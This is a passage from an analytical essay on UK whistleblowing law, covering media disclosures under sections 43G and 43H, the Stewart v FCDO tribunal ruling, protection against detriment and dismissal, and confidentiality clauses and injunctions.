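The tribunal accepted the BBC as a recipient mainly because Marshall had already made the allegations public and ministers were "publicly disputing them". It thought it was reasonable in those circumstances to go to "the UK's public service broadcaster".

This makes sense if the problem was that ministers were misleading the public. A confidential memo to a manager might have improved the next evacuation, but it would not have told viewers that a second official supported Marshall's account. The danger in Kabul was also less immediate by December than in August, so the continuing denials probably made Stewart's case for speaking publicly much stronger. The tribunal's description of the BBC suggests the broadcaster's status mattered too, so a worker who posted the same account on social media could not count on the same result.

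Stewart's disclosure largely repeated earlier claims, and repetition had counted heavily against the surgeon in *Jesudason*. But the surgeon's hospital was acting on an outside review of his concerns, whereas ministers had simply told the public that Marshall was wrong.

Protect argues that civil servants in Stewart's position have no independent regulator to approach. MPs were already prescribed persons in 2021, and Marshall had gone to a committee of MPs, so the FCDO could have suggested that Stewart do the same. But an MP can receive only concerns that fall within some listed body's remit, and probably none of those remits covered the safety of Afghans waiting to leave Kabul. A letter to the committee might therefore also have been a wider disclosure, though easier to justify than an interview.

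### What ministers said in Parliament

Stewart's case depended on official denials, which caused an unusual problem because Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 bars courts from questioning what anybody says in parliamentary proceedings. The FCDO objected to several passages in her witness statement about evidence that officials and others had given to parliamentary committees. Stewart said she needed these passages to explain why she believed her disclosures were true and in the public interest. Her solicitors argued that she was not asking the tribunal to decide whether anyone had misled Parliament.

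The tribunal sought the view of Speaker's Counsel, the House of Commons' senior legal adviser, who thought the protection was wider than this. A litigant may mention what somebody said in Parliament as an undisputed historical fact. But if the two sides dispute its accuracy, the employer has to leave the point unanswered or risk breaching parliamentary privilege. In November 2023 Employment Judge Spencer ordered Stewart to delete four paragraphs and most of a fifth, but let four other passages stay. Neither side appealed.

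The ruling did not defeat her case because Raab and Johnson had also made their denials outside Parliament, where privilege does not apply. A civil servant whose only complaint is that a minister misled the House of Commons would have a much harder case. They may reasonably believe that the public needs to know, but be unable to prove to a tribunal that the minister's statement was false. It would help them to find an interview or press release in which the minister said the same thing.

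### Two claims won and two lost

The full hearing took place in May 2024, and the tribunal issued its judgment on 18 February 2025. It decided four claims.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detriment: suspension | Failed | The suspension was "unavoidable" while the FCDO reviewed her clearance |
| Detriment: loss of security clearance | Succeeded | Her protected disclosure motivated the decision |
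| Automatically unfair dismissal (section 103A) | Failed | The disclosure was not the main reason for dismissal |
| Ordinary unfair dismissal (section 98) | Succeeded | The FCDO did not consider her case that she was a whistleblower, and made little effort to find her another role |

The results look inconsistent because the tribunal had to consider the employer's reasons for each decision separately and distinguish between Stewart's two disclosures. According to Lefevre, it held that the interview was protected but the leak of the emails was not.

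The emails were probably not protected because they did not tend to show a relevant failure. Stewart thought they proved that the Prime Minister was lying, but lying to the public is not on the statutory list. She would have had to connect it to something that is, such as a breach of a legal obligation. The interview was largely about Afghans whom the evacuation had put at risk, whereas the emails contained nothing obvious about them.

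This distinction helps to explain why Stewart's claim over her suspension failed. Kotecha's tweet exposed the leak of classified emails, and almost any department would suspend an official while it investigated that. However, the tribunal found that the FCDO withdrew her clearance in response to the protected disclosure. A disclosure does not have to be an employer's main reason for a detriment, so Stewart could win this claim even if the emails had also influenced the FCDO.

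The Independent reports that the FCDO's barrister had argued that whistleblowing rights did not extend to giving security clearance to people with a record of leaking. Gavin Millar KC, for Stewart, replied that this would "drive a coach and horses through" the 1998 Act. The department's concern was legitimate, because somebody who sends classified emails to a journalist may do it again. But if an employer could withdraw clearance because of a protected disclosure and then dismiss the worker for not having it, the Act would do little to protect anyone whose job requires clearance.

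That is close to what happened to Stewart, so it seems strange that her claim for automatically unfair dismissal failed. The FCDO withdrew her clearance because of a protected disclosure, then dismissed her because she had no clearance. But section 103A applies only if the disclosure was the sole or main reason for the dismissal itself, and the tribunal did not accept that it was. This arguably lets an employer avoid liability under section 103A by punishing the worker in two stages, although the employer may still be liable for the first stage, as the FCDO was. Stewart's unprotected leak also made it harder for her to show that the interview was the main reason for her dismissal.

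A claim of ordinary unfair dismissal does not require a protected disclosure. Under section 98 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, an employer must have a fair reason for dismissal and act reasonably in treating it as sufficient. The tribunal held that no reasonable employer could dismiss someone in Stewart's position through a process that "failed to engage in any way" with her case. Markson (2025), in *FCDO whistleblower hopes to get job back*, adds that there was little real enquiry into whether she could fill one of the department's few roles that did not need clearance, or move elsewhere in the civil service. Those failures would have made the dismissal unfair even if she had lost her clearance for a lawful reason.

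### The missing judgment

The full judgment in *Stewart* is hard to find, which is a problem for lawyers who want to use it. In June 2026 the government's online register of tribunal decisions listed the case under the wrong initial, as *Ms C Stewart v Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2023). The entry dated from September 2023 and contained neither the 2025 judgment nor any decision on compensation. Stewart had told supporters on her fundraising page, *Protecting public interest whistleblowers*, that a minister would be able to redact the tribunal's reasons on national security grounds before the tribunal published them.

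The tribunal left compensation and other remedies to a later hearing. The FCDO said after the judgment that it would review the findings and consider its next steps, but there seems to be no appeal decision. The parties could have settled the amount privately, without a tribunal ruling. Stewart said she hoped to return to the civil service.

Without the tribunal's full reasons, a worker's lawyer has to rely on summaries and the passages that journalists quoted. These are good evidence of the result and of why the tribunal accepted Stewart's disclosure to the BBC, but they are less helpful on details that might decide another case, such as exactly what detriment she feared.

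### What the next worker can use

Collins and Stewart both spoke out about danger to other people, and there is no suggestion that either did it for money. They had learned of the danger through their work, Collins from an expert report and Stewart from her time in the crisis centre. Another internal complaint looked unpromising in both cases, because the Trust did not intend to close the quarry and ministers had publicly rejected Marshall's account.

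Collins gave the *Gazette* a report that the public had never seen, while Stewart mostly confirmed what Marshall had already said. So a worker can win protection with or without handing over a secret document. Stewart's emails fared worse than her interview, which suggests that a worker should check whether each document points to a relevant failure before sending it. An internal email may embarrass the employer and make a better story without helping the worker under section 43B.

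James and West's *FCDO whistleblower wins case against government*, a statement from Stewart's solicitors, called the ruling the first of its kind. In it, Stewart overstated the result by saying the case had "established" a right for civil servants to speak out about systemic failures that endanger lives. Parliament had already given civil servants a conditional right to go to the press, and one Employment Tribunal decided that Stewart met the conditions. Another tribunal could hear similar evidence, decide that she should have taken part in the internal review, and rule against her without making a legal error.

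Elizabeth Gardiner, Protect's chief executive, called the case "unusual and hugely significant", but its unusual facts limit how far other workers can rely on it. Few whistleblowers will go public after a colleague has given evidence to Parliament and the Prime Minister has publicly denied it. If Marshall had gone to the BBC before anyone else had spoken out, he could not have relied on the tribunal's main reason for finding Stewart's choice reasonable.

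## Exceptionally serious failures: going public without a precondition

Section 43H of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* can protect workers who go outside the organisation even if they have not told the employer first and do not fear retaliation or a cover-up. It keeps section 43G's conditions on truth, personal gain and reasonableness, but replaces the three preconditions with a requirement that the relevant failure is exceptionally serious. Section 43H(2) lists only one factor for judging reasonableness, the identity of the recipient, whereas section 43G(3) lists six.

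The shorter list probably makes less difference than it seems to. A tribunal still has to look at all the circumstances, so it can consider whether the danger was continuing, or whether the worker exposed patients' records for no good reason. An employer can argue that a regulator would have acted the same day. But the mere fact that a worker did not report internally first should not count against them, since that would bring back the requirement that section 43H removes.

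The recipient's identity still matters. A care worker who discovers that a colleague is abusing a child can easily justify ringing the police, but would find it much harder to justify giving the child's story to a newspaper.

### The cases Parliament had in mind

When the Lords first debated the Bill, on 11 May 1998, its sponsor, Lord Borrie, gave the sexual abuse of a minor as an example of an exceptionally serious matter. The minister, Lord Haskel, described wrongdoing "so exceptionally serious that it must be disclosed immediately", before the worker has time to find out whether there is a prescribed person for it (Hansard, 1998).

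In Borrie's example, the abuse of one child is enough, so a failure can be exceptionally serious without having many victims. Child abuse is not rare either, so "exceptionally" can hardly mean only that the wrongdoing is rare.

Borrie also told the Lords about Judy Jones, deputy matron of a Yorkshire nursing home, who suspected the manager of sexually abusing women with dementia. The manager's wife owned the home. Jones feared that reporting him to the authorities would come down to his word against hers and might destroy her career. With help from the charity Public Concern at Work, she collected what Borrie called incontrovertible evidence and then went to the police. The manager had been assaulting people in his care for about nine years, and he went to prison for four years.

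Borrie did not say that her case would come under section 43H, and her fear of retaliation might have been enough under section 43G. But her case shows how the need for speed can conflict with the condition on truth. A worker who rings a newspaper on a first suspicion may not yet have reasonable grounds for believing it, however terrible the suspected crime, even though section 43H does not require incontrovertible evidence.

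Lord McCarthy, a Labour peer, asked how the average worker was supposed to tell an exceptionally serious matter from one that was just serious. In committee on 5 June he moved an amendment under which the worker would only have needed to believe, on reasonable grounds, that the failure was "very serious". This would have lowered the threshold and made the test depend on the worker's belief. McCarthy argued almost entirely for the lower threshold. "Exceptional" sounded to him like a statistic, as if workers had to calculate whether the wrongdoing was in the top 5% of illegality.

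Haskel resisted the change, saying that the government meant the section to apply only in "very rare cases" (Hansard, 1998). He said that some failures would be very serious but hardly exceptional, and that workers who disclosed those would have to rely on the Bill's other provisions. He promised that official guidance would help people tell the difference, and McCarthy withdrew the amendment.

### Two disclosures by a chemist

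Suppose a chemist at a water company sees on a Friday evening that three separate tests have found a poisonous solvent in the supply to 20,000 homes. According to the company's safety manual, the concentration could be fatal. She then reads an email from the managing director ordering staff not to warn anybody before Monday's board meeting. She rings the water regulator and gets a recorded message, so she rings the local radio station, which tells listeners not to drink from the tap.

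She has not reported the problem to anyone, and she may have no reason to expect retaliation, so she could well fail under section 43G. Section 43H should protect her because people could die over the weekend, the tests give her good grounds for what she says, and she wants nothing in return. The company's best argument would be that she should have tried the public health authorities or the emergency services. She could reply that residents needed to know at once and that local radio could tell them. She could not say this if she had given the story to a national magazine for its next monthly issue.

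Now suppose there is no solvent, but the chemist finds that a manager has spent six months inventing results for taste and colour tests that nobody carried out. All the tests for poisons were genuine. The manager has been dishonest, the company has probably broken its legal duties, and the same 20,000 homes are affected. This still looks like one of Haskel's very serious but hardly exceptional failures. If she goes straight to the radio station, she will probably need to show under section 43G that she feared retaliation. She could have avoided having to show this by reporting the invented results to the company first.

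### Who bears the risk of misjudging seriousness

On the wording of section 43H, the chemist's own opinion of how serious the invented results are does not seem to count. The condition on truth depends on what the worker "reasonably believes", but the condition on seriousness is that the failure "is" of an exceptionally serious nature. Elsewhere in Part IVA, Parliament mentioned belief when it wanted belief to be enough. Under section 43F, for example, the worker only has to reasonably believe that the failure is within the regulator's remit. The natural inference is that the tribunal decides for itself how serious the failure was, and a worker who overestimates it loses protection, even if the mistake was understandable.

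The 1998 debate gives this reading some support. Haskel referred to failures that are "objectively judged to be exceptionally serious". Baroness Miller, speaking for the Opposition, disliked the belief wording in McCarthy's amendment because she thought a whistleblower should need a better case than belief. However, McCarthy had described the existing clause as if it already depended on belief, and nobody expressly corrected him. Haskel was also mainly explaining why he preferred "exceptionally" to "very". Under *Pepper v Hart* (1993), courts can use ministers' statements to interpret an Act only if its wording is ambiguous, obscure or leads to absurdity, and the statement must be clear. Haskel was fairly clear that somebody other than the worker judges how serious the failure is, but he did not deal with a worker who gets the facts wrong.

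Suppose the laboratory's instrument was faulty and the water was clean all along. If "is" requires that an exceptionally serious failure really occurred, the chemist loses because of a fault she could not have known about. That would be strange, because the condition on truth requires only a reasonable belief, and that allowance would have little point if only accurate reports could succeed.

Section 43B(5) offers a solution by defining "the relevant failure", in relation to a qualifying disclosure, as the matter falling within the statutory list. *Babula* shows that a disclosure can qualify even if no failure happened, so "the relevant failure" must be able to mean the failure that the information reasonably appeared to show. An employer could reply that section 43B(5) refers only to the listed items, not to the preceding words about belief. But on that reading, a tribunal applying section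 43G could not assess "the seriousness of the relevant failure" whenever a worker had made an honest mistake, and Parliament can hardly have intended that.

The best reading is probably that the tribunal takes the facts as the worker reasonably believed them to be, but decides for itself whether a failure of that kind would be exceptionally serious. On that reading, the chemist with the faulty instrument could win. She would lose if the instrument was working and showed a level that could cause only mild nausea, even if she thought any breach of the legal limit was an emergency.

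Section 43H does not contain a belief test for seriousness, but a worker could argue for a more generous reading in which a reasonable belief is also enough. Workers in an emergency have to decide quickly and without a lawyer, and a belief test can be demanding enough to exclude some sincere workers. In *Ian Wilson v The Pension Regulator* (2026), an Employment Tribunal applied the belief test in section 43B to an analyst who had raised three concerns about the regulator's work. It accepted that he was sincere but held that none of his beliefs was reasonable. On one of the cases, he had admitted his inexperience, and a more senior analyst had explained why it was too early for the regulator to use its powers.

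No appellate decision seems to have settled the point, and few decisions apply section 43H. Stewart relied on that section as an alternative, but the reasoning Linklaters reports in her case concerns section 43G. Collins's leak about the poisoned landfill might have come under either section.

Because there is so little case law on section 43H, a worker should avoid relying on it alone. A short email to the employer before calling a radio station would meet section 43G's precondition of an earlier report, so the worker could fall back on that section if the tribunal did not think the failure exceptionally serious. This does not apply if the email would give someone time to destroy evidence or harm a victim.

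### Dangers that may never happen

The solvent was already in the water, but many of the worst dangers are less certain. Suppose an engineer has calculations showing a 1 in 20 chance that a dam above a town of 3,000 people will fail this winter, and the owner has told the council that the dam is sound.

Section 43B covers failures that are "likely" as well as those that have already happened. Section 43H uses the same defined term, "the relevant failure", so an exceptionally serious failure can presumably be one that has not happened yet. Section 43G(3) also refers to whether the relevant failure "is likely to occur in the future". This suggests that Parliament was content to use the term for future events, which would help answer an employer who objected that a failure cannot be serious until it exists.

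The word "likely" is a bigger obstacle. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), the EAT held that a breach of a legal obligation is likely only if it is more probable than not. In *Babula*, the Court of Appeal later disapproved a different part of that decision. If the engineer had to show that the dam would probably collapse, a 5% chance would be far too low.

The health and safety heading does not require that, because it covers cases where anybody's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". People who sleep below an unsound dam are in danger now, even though it will probably hold. The environmental heading is narrower, because the environment must be likely to be "damaged". If the dam held back mining waste above an uninhabited valley, a 5% chance of ruining the river would probably not be enough. The engineer would need another heading, such as a breach of the owner's legal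 duty to maintain the dam.

Even if the disclosure qualifies, a danger that will probably come to nothing may not be exceptionally serious. An employer would argue that seriousness depends partly on probability. Airlines and chemical plants always carry some small chance of disaster, so if the possibility of many deaths were enough by itself, staff throughout those industries could ignore the preconditions. The exception would then not be limited to Haskel's "very rare cases".

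The worker can point out that section 43G(3) lists the seriousness of a failure separately from whether it is likely to occur, so Parliament seems to have considered them distinct. The phrase "of an exceptionally serious nature" also emphasises the kind of failure, which can be grave before anyone is hurt.

The disasters behind the 1998 Act also support the worker's case. Borrie told the Lords that staff had warned on five occasions that ferries were sailing with their bow doors open, before the loss of life at Zeebrugge (Hansard 1998, debate of 19 June). It would be hard to defend a ruling that this practice was less than exceptionally serious because the next crossing would probably end safely.

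But Borrie used Zeebrugge to explain why workers should tell the people in charge. The warnings had never reached the ferry company's board, and the company escaped criminal liability. He contrasted this with a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay on which four schoolchildren died. A member of staff had warned the managing director in writing, and the director went to prison for two years. So although the ferry example is good evidence that Parliament cared about warnings of future disasters, it is weak evidence that Parliament wanted workers to take them to the press first.

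A tribunal might do better to compare the danger with the level of risk that the public or a regulator had accepted than to multiply deaths by probabilities, which it probably would not do anyway. An airline that secretly skips engine inspections exposes its passengers to a different risk from the small, known one that remains under an approved maintenance schedule, even if the next flight will almost certainly land safely. On this approach the engineer has a strong case, because the chance of collapse is substantial and the owner has hidden it from the council. His case would be weak if the chance were one in a million and other engineers disputed even that.

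Timing would matter under the reasonableness test. If the engineer contacts a newspaper in May about a danger that begins in November, a tribunal will ask why he did not go to the Environment Agency, which regulates large reservoirs in England. If the water were already rising, he would have a much better reason to warn the town directly.

He must also reasonably believe that what he tells the newspaper is substantially true. A claim that the dam will collapse would contradict his own figures. He would be safer saying that the calculations give a 1 in 20 chance of collapse this winter and that the owner told the council the dam was sound.

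## What protection gives a worker who has gone public, and what it leaves exposed

Suppose a tribunal accepts that the royalties clerk made a protected disclosure when she told a newspaper about the underpaid authors. She wins compensation only if that disclosure was a reason for how the publisher treated her. How important a reason it must be depends on what the publisher did.

If the publisher withheld her bonus, she can claim for a detriment under section 47B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. The disclosure must have materially influenced the decision, meaning that its influence was more than trivial (*Fecitt v NHS Manchester*, Court of Appeal, 2011). If the publisher sacked her, she has to claim automatically unfair dismissal under section 103A, and the disclosure must be the sole or main reason for the dismissal.

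The same motives can therefore produce different results. Perhaps the finance director was already unhappy with the clerk's timekeeping, and the newspaper story made him angrier. If he withheld her bonus for both reasons, she should win, but if he dismissed her for both, she wins only if the story mattered more to him than the timekeeping.

The employer has to show why it subjected a worker to a detriment, and a tribunal may draw its own conclusions if the explanation is poor. But a worker who correctly reports wrongdoing and suffers for it can still lose. In *Fecitt*, three nurses correctly reported that a colleague had exaggerated his qualifications, and other staff turned on them. Their employer redeployed two of the nurses and stopped giving the third any shifts. The employer won because the tribunal accepted that it acted to repair a workplace that had stopped functioning, not because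 of the disclosures.

An employer cannot avoid section 103A by leaving the dismissal to a manager who doesn't know the real reason for it. In *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019), a line manager who resented an employee's disclosures made up evidence that she was bad at her job, and another manager believed it and dismissed her. The Supreme Court treated her disclosures as the real reason for the dismissal.

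### When the employer thinks the disclosure was unprotected

*Beatt v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2017) shows that believing the dismissal was lawful is no defence for an employer that sacks somebody for talking to a journalist.

Dr Beatt complained that the trust had suspended one of his key assistants more or less in the middle of an operation. According to Employment Law Worldview, a coroner later accepted that the suspension may have contributed to the patient's death. Beatt also complained about other members of his team. The trust decided that he had acted out of malice and dismissed him for misconduct. It admitted that it dismissed him because of his disclosures, but said they were "unsubstantiated and unproven" and therefore unprotected.

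The trust's argument had some basis in ordinary unfair dismissal law. An employer can fairly dismiss someone for a theft they did not commit if it investigated properly and reasonably believed they were guilty. The Court of Appeal refused to extend this approach to whistleblowing. Clarkslegal's *Employer's belief disclosure was not protected was not relevant* sets out the two questions the court thought a tribunal should answer: whether the disclosure was the reason for the dismissal, and whether it met the statutory tests for protection. The employer's opinion is irrelevant to the second question. If it counted, an employer could defeat most claims by saying it had detected some malice or self-interest in the complaint.

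This rule makes it risky for an employer to rely entirely on the argument that a media disclosure was unprotected. An employer that says it dismissed a worker because she went to the press, and that she had no right to do so, has admitted why it dismissed her. If the tribunal then finds that she met the conditions in section 43G, the employer has very little left to argue. Lord Justice Underhill advised employers to dismiss a whistleblower only if they were as confident as they reasonably could be that the disclosures were unprotected, or that they could separate the disclosures from the way the worker made them.

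The worker takes a similar risk. The clerk's sincere belief that the law protected her does not help if a tribunal later decides she should have given the publisher more time.

### Suing a colleague over a dismissal

Some employees could avoid the stricter test for dismissals by claiming against the colleague who had got them sacked, until the Supreme Court ended this in December 2026.

The problem came from Parliament's 2013 reforms. *Fecitt* had shown that an employer was not liable when colleagues victimised a whistleblower. Parliament responded by making those colleagues personally liable for detriments, and the employer liable too unless the employer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent them. But it did not change section 47B(2), which bars an employee from using section 47B if the detriment "amounts to dismissal (within the meaning of Part X)". Part X covers unfair dismissal.

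In *Timis v Osipov* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that section 47B(2) did not prevent an employee from suing the individuals responsible for a dismissal. Osipov had been chief executive of an oil company that became insolvent, and two of its directors were liable for more than £1.7 million. The decision also helped other employees. If a colleague was liable for the dismissal as a detriment, the employer was too, and the employee only had to show that the disclosure had materially influenced the dismissal.

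Ian Rice, head of UK sales at Wicked Vision, tried to use this route. The company dismissed him in February 2021 and gave redundancy as the reason, according to *Barton Turns Developments Limited (Appellant) v Treadwell (Respondent)*, the UK Supreme Court's summary of his case and a linked one. Rice alleged that the company's owner, Mr Strang, had decided to dismiss him for making protected disclosures. He wanted to claim against the company for Strang's act without suing Strang. The EAT refused to let him, but in Gail Treadwell's case against Barton Turns Developments it decided it had to follow *Osipov*.

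The Court of Appeal heard both cases together in 2025. It disagreed with *Osipov* but considered itself bound by that decision, so it ruled for the employees. The court called the position "plainly unsatisfactory", as quoted in Browne Jacobson's *Whistleblowing detriment vs dismissal*.

In the Supreme Court, Wicked Vision and Barton Turns' *Appellants' Case* argued that section 103A is the only route the Act gives an employee for claiming that a disclosure caused a dismissal. The employees' *Respondents' Case* answered that it made no sense for a colleague to be liable for demoting a whistleblower but not for getting them sacked. It also pointed out that the employers' interpretation would treat employees worse than other workers, because section 47B(2) excludes only employees. A freelancer who loses a contract partly because of a disclosure can still rely on the material influence test.

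The employers won on 2 December 2026. The court overturned *Osipov* and held that a dismissal is always, in law, the employer's act, according to a report from the winning barrister's chambers (Crane, 2026, *Richard Leiper KC acts for successful appellant in Wicked Vision v Rice*). An employee can therefore claim for dismissal only against the employer and only under Part X. The court recognised that this means a higher test of causation, but attributed the difference to the two separate regimes Parliament had enacted.

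The employers' reading gives a permanent journalist a weaker claim than a freelancer, which is hard to justify. But it fits the words of section 47B(2) more naturally, and Parliament could have amended that subsection in 2013 if it had wanted a different result.

The ruling makes what happens before dismissal more important for an employee who has gone to the press. Colleagues and employers can still be liable for a suspension, a demotion or a withdrawn privilege if the disclosure materially influenced it. Josie Stewart's claim over her security clearance succeeded on that basis, although her claim under section 103A failed. The ruling matters most if the employer has no money, because the employee can no longer recover compensation for the dismissal from the director who ordered it.

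### What a successful claim brings

The two claims now divide as follows.

| | Detriment (section 47B) | Automatically unfair dismissal (section 103A) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Any worker, except an employee complaining of dismissal | Employees only |
| Role of the disclosure | A material influence | The sole or main reason |
| Who may have to pay | The employer and any responsible colleague | The employer |
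| Compensation | No cap; can cover injury to feelings | No cap; financial loss and a basic award, but not injury to feelings |
| Interim relief | Not available | Available if the employee applies within seven days |

Automatically unfair dismissal has long had two big advantages for employees over the ordinary kind. Brabners' *Is an employer's belief that the whistle-blowing disclosure was not legally protected* explains that the employee does not need two years' service and that compensation is unlimited. Under the *Employment Rights Act 2025*, the qualifying period for ordinary claims is due to fall to six months on 1 January 2027, and the cap on ordinary awards is due to be removed. An employee who has gone public but is unsure of meeting section 43G would then have much more to gain from also claiming ordinary unfair dismissal, as Stewart did.

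Compensation is uncapped but depends largely on what the worker has lost, so an award can be small. A dismissed employee who finds an equally well-paid job after a month has lost about a month's pay. Awards are largest for people who can show that the dismissal ended a well-paid career. A tribunal can also reduce compensation if the worker was partly to blame for the dismissal or made the disclosure in bad faith.

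Interim relief can keep the employee paid until the full hearing. If the employer won't take the employee back, the tribunal can order it to treat the contract as continuing, and the employee normally keeps the money even if the claim later fails. But the employee must apply within seven days of the job ending, and the hearing is short. The required "pretty good chance" of success is especially difficult to show after a media disclosure, because the judge must predict the outcome on truth, personal gain, the preconditions and reasonableness, as well as on the reason for dismissal.

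The time limit for the claim itself has traditionally been three months less a day from the dismissal or detriment. A worker must first attempt conciliation through Acas, a public service, and this can extend the limit. The *Employment Rights Act 2025* provides for a six-month limit, which ministers said would not start before October 2026. A worker who hasn't checked that the longer limit applies to their claim is much safer assuming they have three months. Each detriment has its own deadline, though a worker may be able to count from the last of a series of similar acts. Somebody suspended in January and sacked in June could be too late to complain of the suspension if they wait for the disciplinary outcome.

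A worker also needs the money and patience to pursue a claim for years. Rice was dismissed in February 2021 and waited almost six years for the courts to decide which claims he could bring. Elena Bibescu, an accountant, lost her job in June 2020. Her detriment claim was still undecided in 2026 because the Employment Tribunal had not ruled on it in its September 2022 judgment, as the Employment Appeal Tribunal noted.

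Those delays put pressure on workers to settle. They also make the success rate in tribunal judgments a poor guide to a worker's chances, because it leaves out workers who settled on good terms and those who gave up.

### Punishment for something other than the disclosure

Part IVA protects the disclosure, but an employer may still punish a worker for something else they did at the same time.

The standard example is *Bolton School v Evans* (2006). Evans, a teacher, thought his school's new computer network was insecure. He broke into it to prove the point and told the school what he had done. The school gave him a written warning. He resigned and claimed that it had punished him for whistleblowing. The Court of Appeal decided that the school had disciplined him for breaking in. His concern about security may have been sincere and correct, but the Act did not give him a right to investigate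 by any means he chose.

The decision matters to anyone who collects evidence for a journalist. If the royalties clerk copies the statements she handles every day, the publisher will find it hard to treat the copying as separate from the disclosure. But if she guesses the finance director's password and downloads his whole mailbox, *Bolton School* is directly against her, probably even if the mailbox contained proof of the underpayments.

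*Panayiotou v Chief Constable of Hampshire* (2014) extended this idea. Panayiotou was a police officer whose concerns about his force's treatment of crime victims proved largely justified. Dissatisfied with the response, he kept campaigning, and he was also absent from work for long periods. The EAT upheld a finding that the force dismissed him because this combination had made him unmanageable, not because of his original disclosures.

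An employer could describe almost any persistent whistleblower as unmanageable, particularly if it had ignored the first complaint. After *Beatt*, Employment Law Worldview suggested that an employer could rely on this distinction only if the worker's conduct was seriously unreasonable. The Court of Appeal rejected that threshold in *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022).

Ms Kong, an auditor at a bank, made a protected disclosure about one of its legal templates. In the argument that followed, she questioned the professional awareness of Ms Harding, the bank's head of legal. The bank dismissed Kong. The Employment Tribunal found that the main reason was this criticism, not the disclosure, so her claim that she was dismissed for whistleblowing failed. The Court of Appeal let that finding stand. Her detriment claim had a less strict test of cause, and the tribunal agreed that the disclosure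 had materially influenced her treatment, but she had brought that claim too late.

*Kong* is an uncomfortable decision because it is hard to report that a legal document is defective without implying something about the person responsible for it. The court did try to limit the ruling's effect. According to WorkNest, the court said that criticising or upsetting colleagues will rarely be entirely separate from the disclosure, and that tribunals must look carefully at the employer's explanation if the whistleblower did nothing wrong. WorkNest contrasts Kong's case with an easier one, in which an employee raises a safety concern and makes racist comments about his manager while doing so.

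These cases should not allow an employer to treat contact with the press as separate misconduct, because telling the journalist is the disclosure. The National Trust sacked Peter Collins for breaking its rules on dealing with the press, and he still won. An employer has a better argument if the worker posted the story from the company's account, insulted a colleague in it or abandoned a shift to give the interview.

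### An employer that answers back

A worker who tells a newspaper can expect the employer to reply publicly, which is unlikely if the worker tells only a manager. The courts have given employers a good deal of freedom to make such replies.

In *Jesudason*, the Employment Tribunal thought that the Alder Hey trust's letters dismissing the surgeon's allegations were not a detriment to him. Sir Patrick Elias disagreed in the Court of Appeal, because a reasonable worker could well feel disadvantaged when an employer tells others that the worker's serious and partly justified concerns are baseless. The letters were a detriment even though the trust had no wish to harm him.

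Jesudason lost on causation. The trust would not have written the letters if he had never complained, but that was not enough. Elias accepted that the trust wrote them to limit the damage and correct what it saw as misleading information, and that the protected disclosures did not motivate it. On this approach, an employer's reply can be wrong and can harm the worker without being unlawful under section 47B.

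Dr Christopher Day fared no better in the Employment Appeal Tribunal (*Dr Christopher Day v Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust*, 2025). His first claim against the trust, over patient-safety concerns he had raised as a trainee, attracted national publicity. He settled it in October 2018 after giving evidence. The trust then published three statements about the case and wrote 18 letters to MPs and public officials.

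Much of the argument was about why Day had settled. He said publicly that the trust had threatened him with its legal costs. In December 2018 the trust called this "simply untrue" and said his lawyers had approached it because his case was going badly. In its January statement, the trust added that Day's lawyers had asked about costs, and that its own lawyers had replied that there would be "an issue as to costs" if the tribunal found his evidence untruthful. The trust understandably did not regard this as a threat, but a claimant who was still giving evidence might reasonably have done so.

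The Employment Tribunal found that one of the trust's statements was a detriment to Day, but that his protected disclosures had not caused it. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal, Mr Justice Sheldon upheld that conclusion but found two mistakes. The tribunal had not decided whether it was a detriment for the trust to leave its statements online after the Care Quality Commission raised concerns about them. It had also been wrong to think that section 47B could not apply because Day no longer worked for the trust. Neither mistake changed the result, because the disclosures had not materially influenced what the trust did.

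The second correction helps workers who go public after leaving, because a former employer can still be liable for retaliation. An example would be a reference that calls someone disloyal for speaking to the BBC.

It is less clear how far *Jesudason* and *Day* apply to an employer's reply to a protected media disclosure. Jesudason's disclosures to broadcasters were unprotected, and Day relied on concerns he had raised years before the trust published its statements. If the clerk's interview is protected and the publisher attacks her the next morning, she can argue the interview must have had more than a trivial influence on the attack. The publisher would answer that it was defending its reputation, as Alder Hey had been.

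The publisher's answer seems right for a statement that says her figures are wrong and explains why. Part IVA does not stop employers from answering public accusations, and readers benefit from hearing both accounts. The answer would be much less convincing if the publisher also revealed her disciplinary record or told other publishers not to hire her. Those steps would do little to correct the story, so a tribunal could more easily infer that the publisher wanted to punish her for telling it.

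### The confidentiality clause

Section 43J makes a promise of confidentiality void "in so far as" it would prevent a protected disclosure. It applies to any agreement between a worker and their employer, including one that settles a legal claim. The clerk could accept £20,000 to drop a tribunal claim, promise never to discuss the publisher's business, and still be free to make a protected disclosure about it a year later. The section does not mention agreements with anyone else, so it may not help a worker who signed a separate confidentiality agreement with a client.

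Section 43J voids the clause only "in so far as" it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The rest of the clause stands, and a disclosure that fails any of the tests gets no protection, even if it nearly met them. If the clerk gives the newspaper her figures two weeks too early to be reasonable, she has no whistleblowing claim and the clause binds her in full. The publisher could dismiss her for breaking it, sue her for any loss, and ask a court to make her return the documents.

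If the employer hears about the story in advance, it can ask the High Court for an injunction to stop the disclosure. The judge may then have a few days to assess conditions that an Employment Tribunal would consider after weeks of evidence. A worker cannot avoid this by asking the tribunal for a ruling first, because tribunals decide claims about things that have already happened.

Under section 12 of the Human Rights Act 1998, a court must not grant an employer an injunction stopping publication before trial unless the employer is likely to show that publication should not be allowed. In *Cream Holdings v Banerjee* (2004), an accountant dismissed by a nightclub group gave copies of its documents to the *Liverpool Echo*, saying they showed wrongdoing. The House of Lords held that "likely" usually means more likely than not, and lifted the injunction against further publication.

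*Cream Holdings* was about the law of confidence, which has its own public interest defence, so a worker who fails the tests in section 43G may still defeat an injunction. But the defence does not get the worker's job back. A High Court case is also expensive, and the court usually orders the loser to pay the winner's legal costs, which tribunals rarely do.

Employers sometimes sue whistleblowers. The High Court's *Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board v Korashi* (2012) records that Dr Korashi's former employer won summary judgment against him at a hearing he did not attend. The court also threw out his counterclaim and ordered him to disclose information, which he had done by the time he asked it to set the judgment aside.

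## Should going public be the last resort?

Under Part IVA, a worker who is right about the wrongdoing can still lose protection by telling a journalist too soon. There are three arguments for this harsh rule: people close to a problem can usually fix it fastest, publicity can hurt innocent people, and employers have more reason to listen if ignoring staff makes it easier for those staff to take their concerns outside the organisation.

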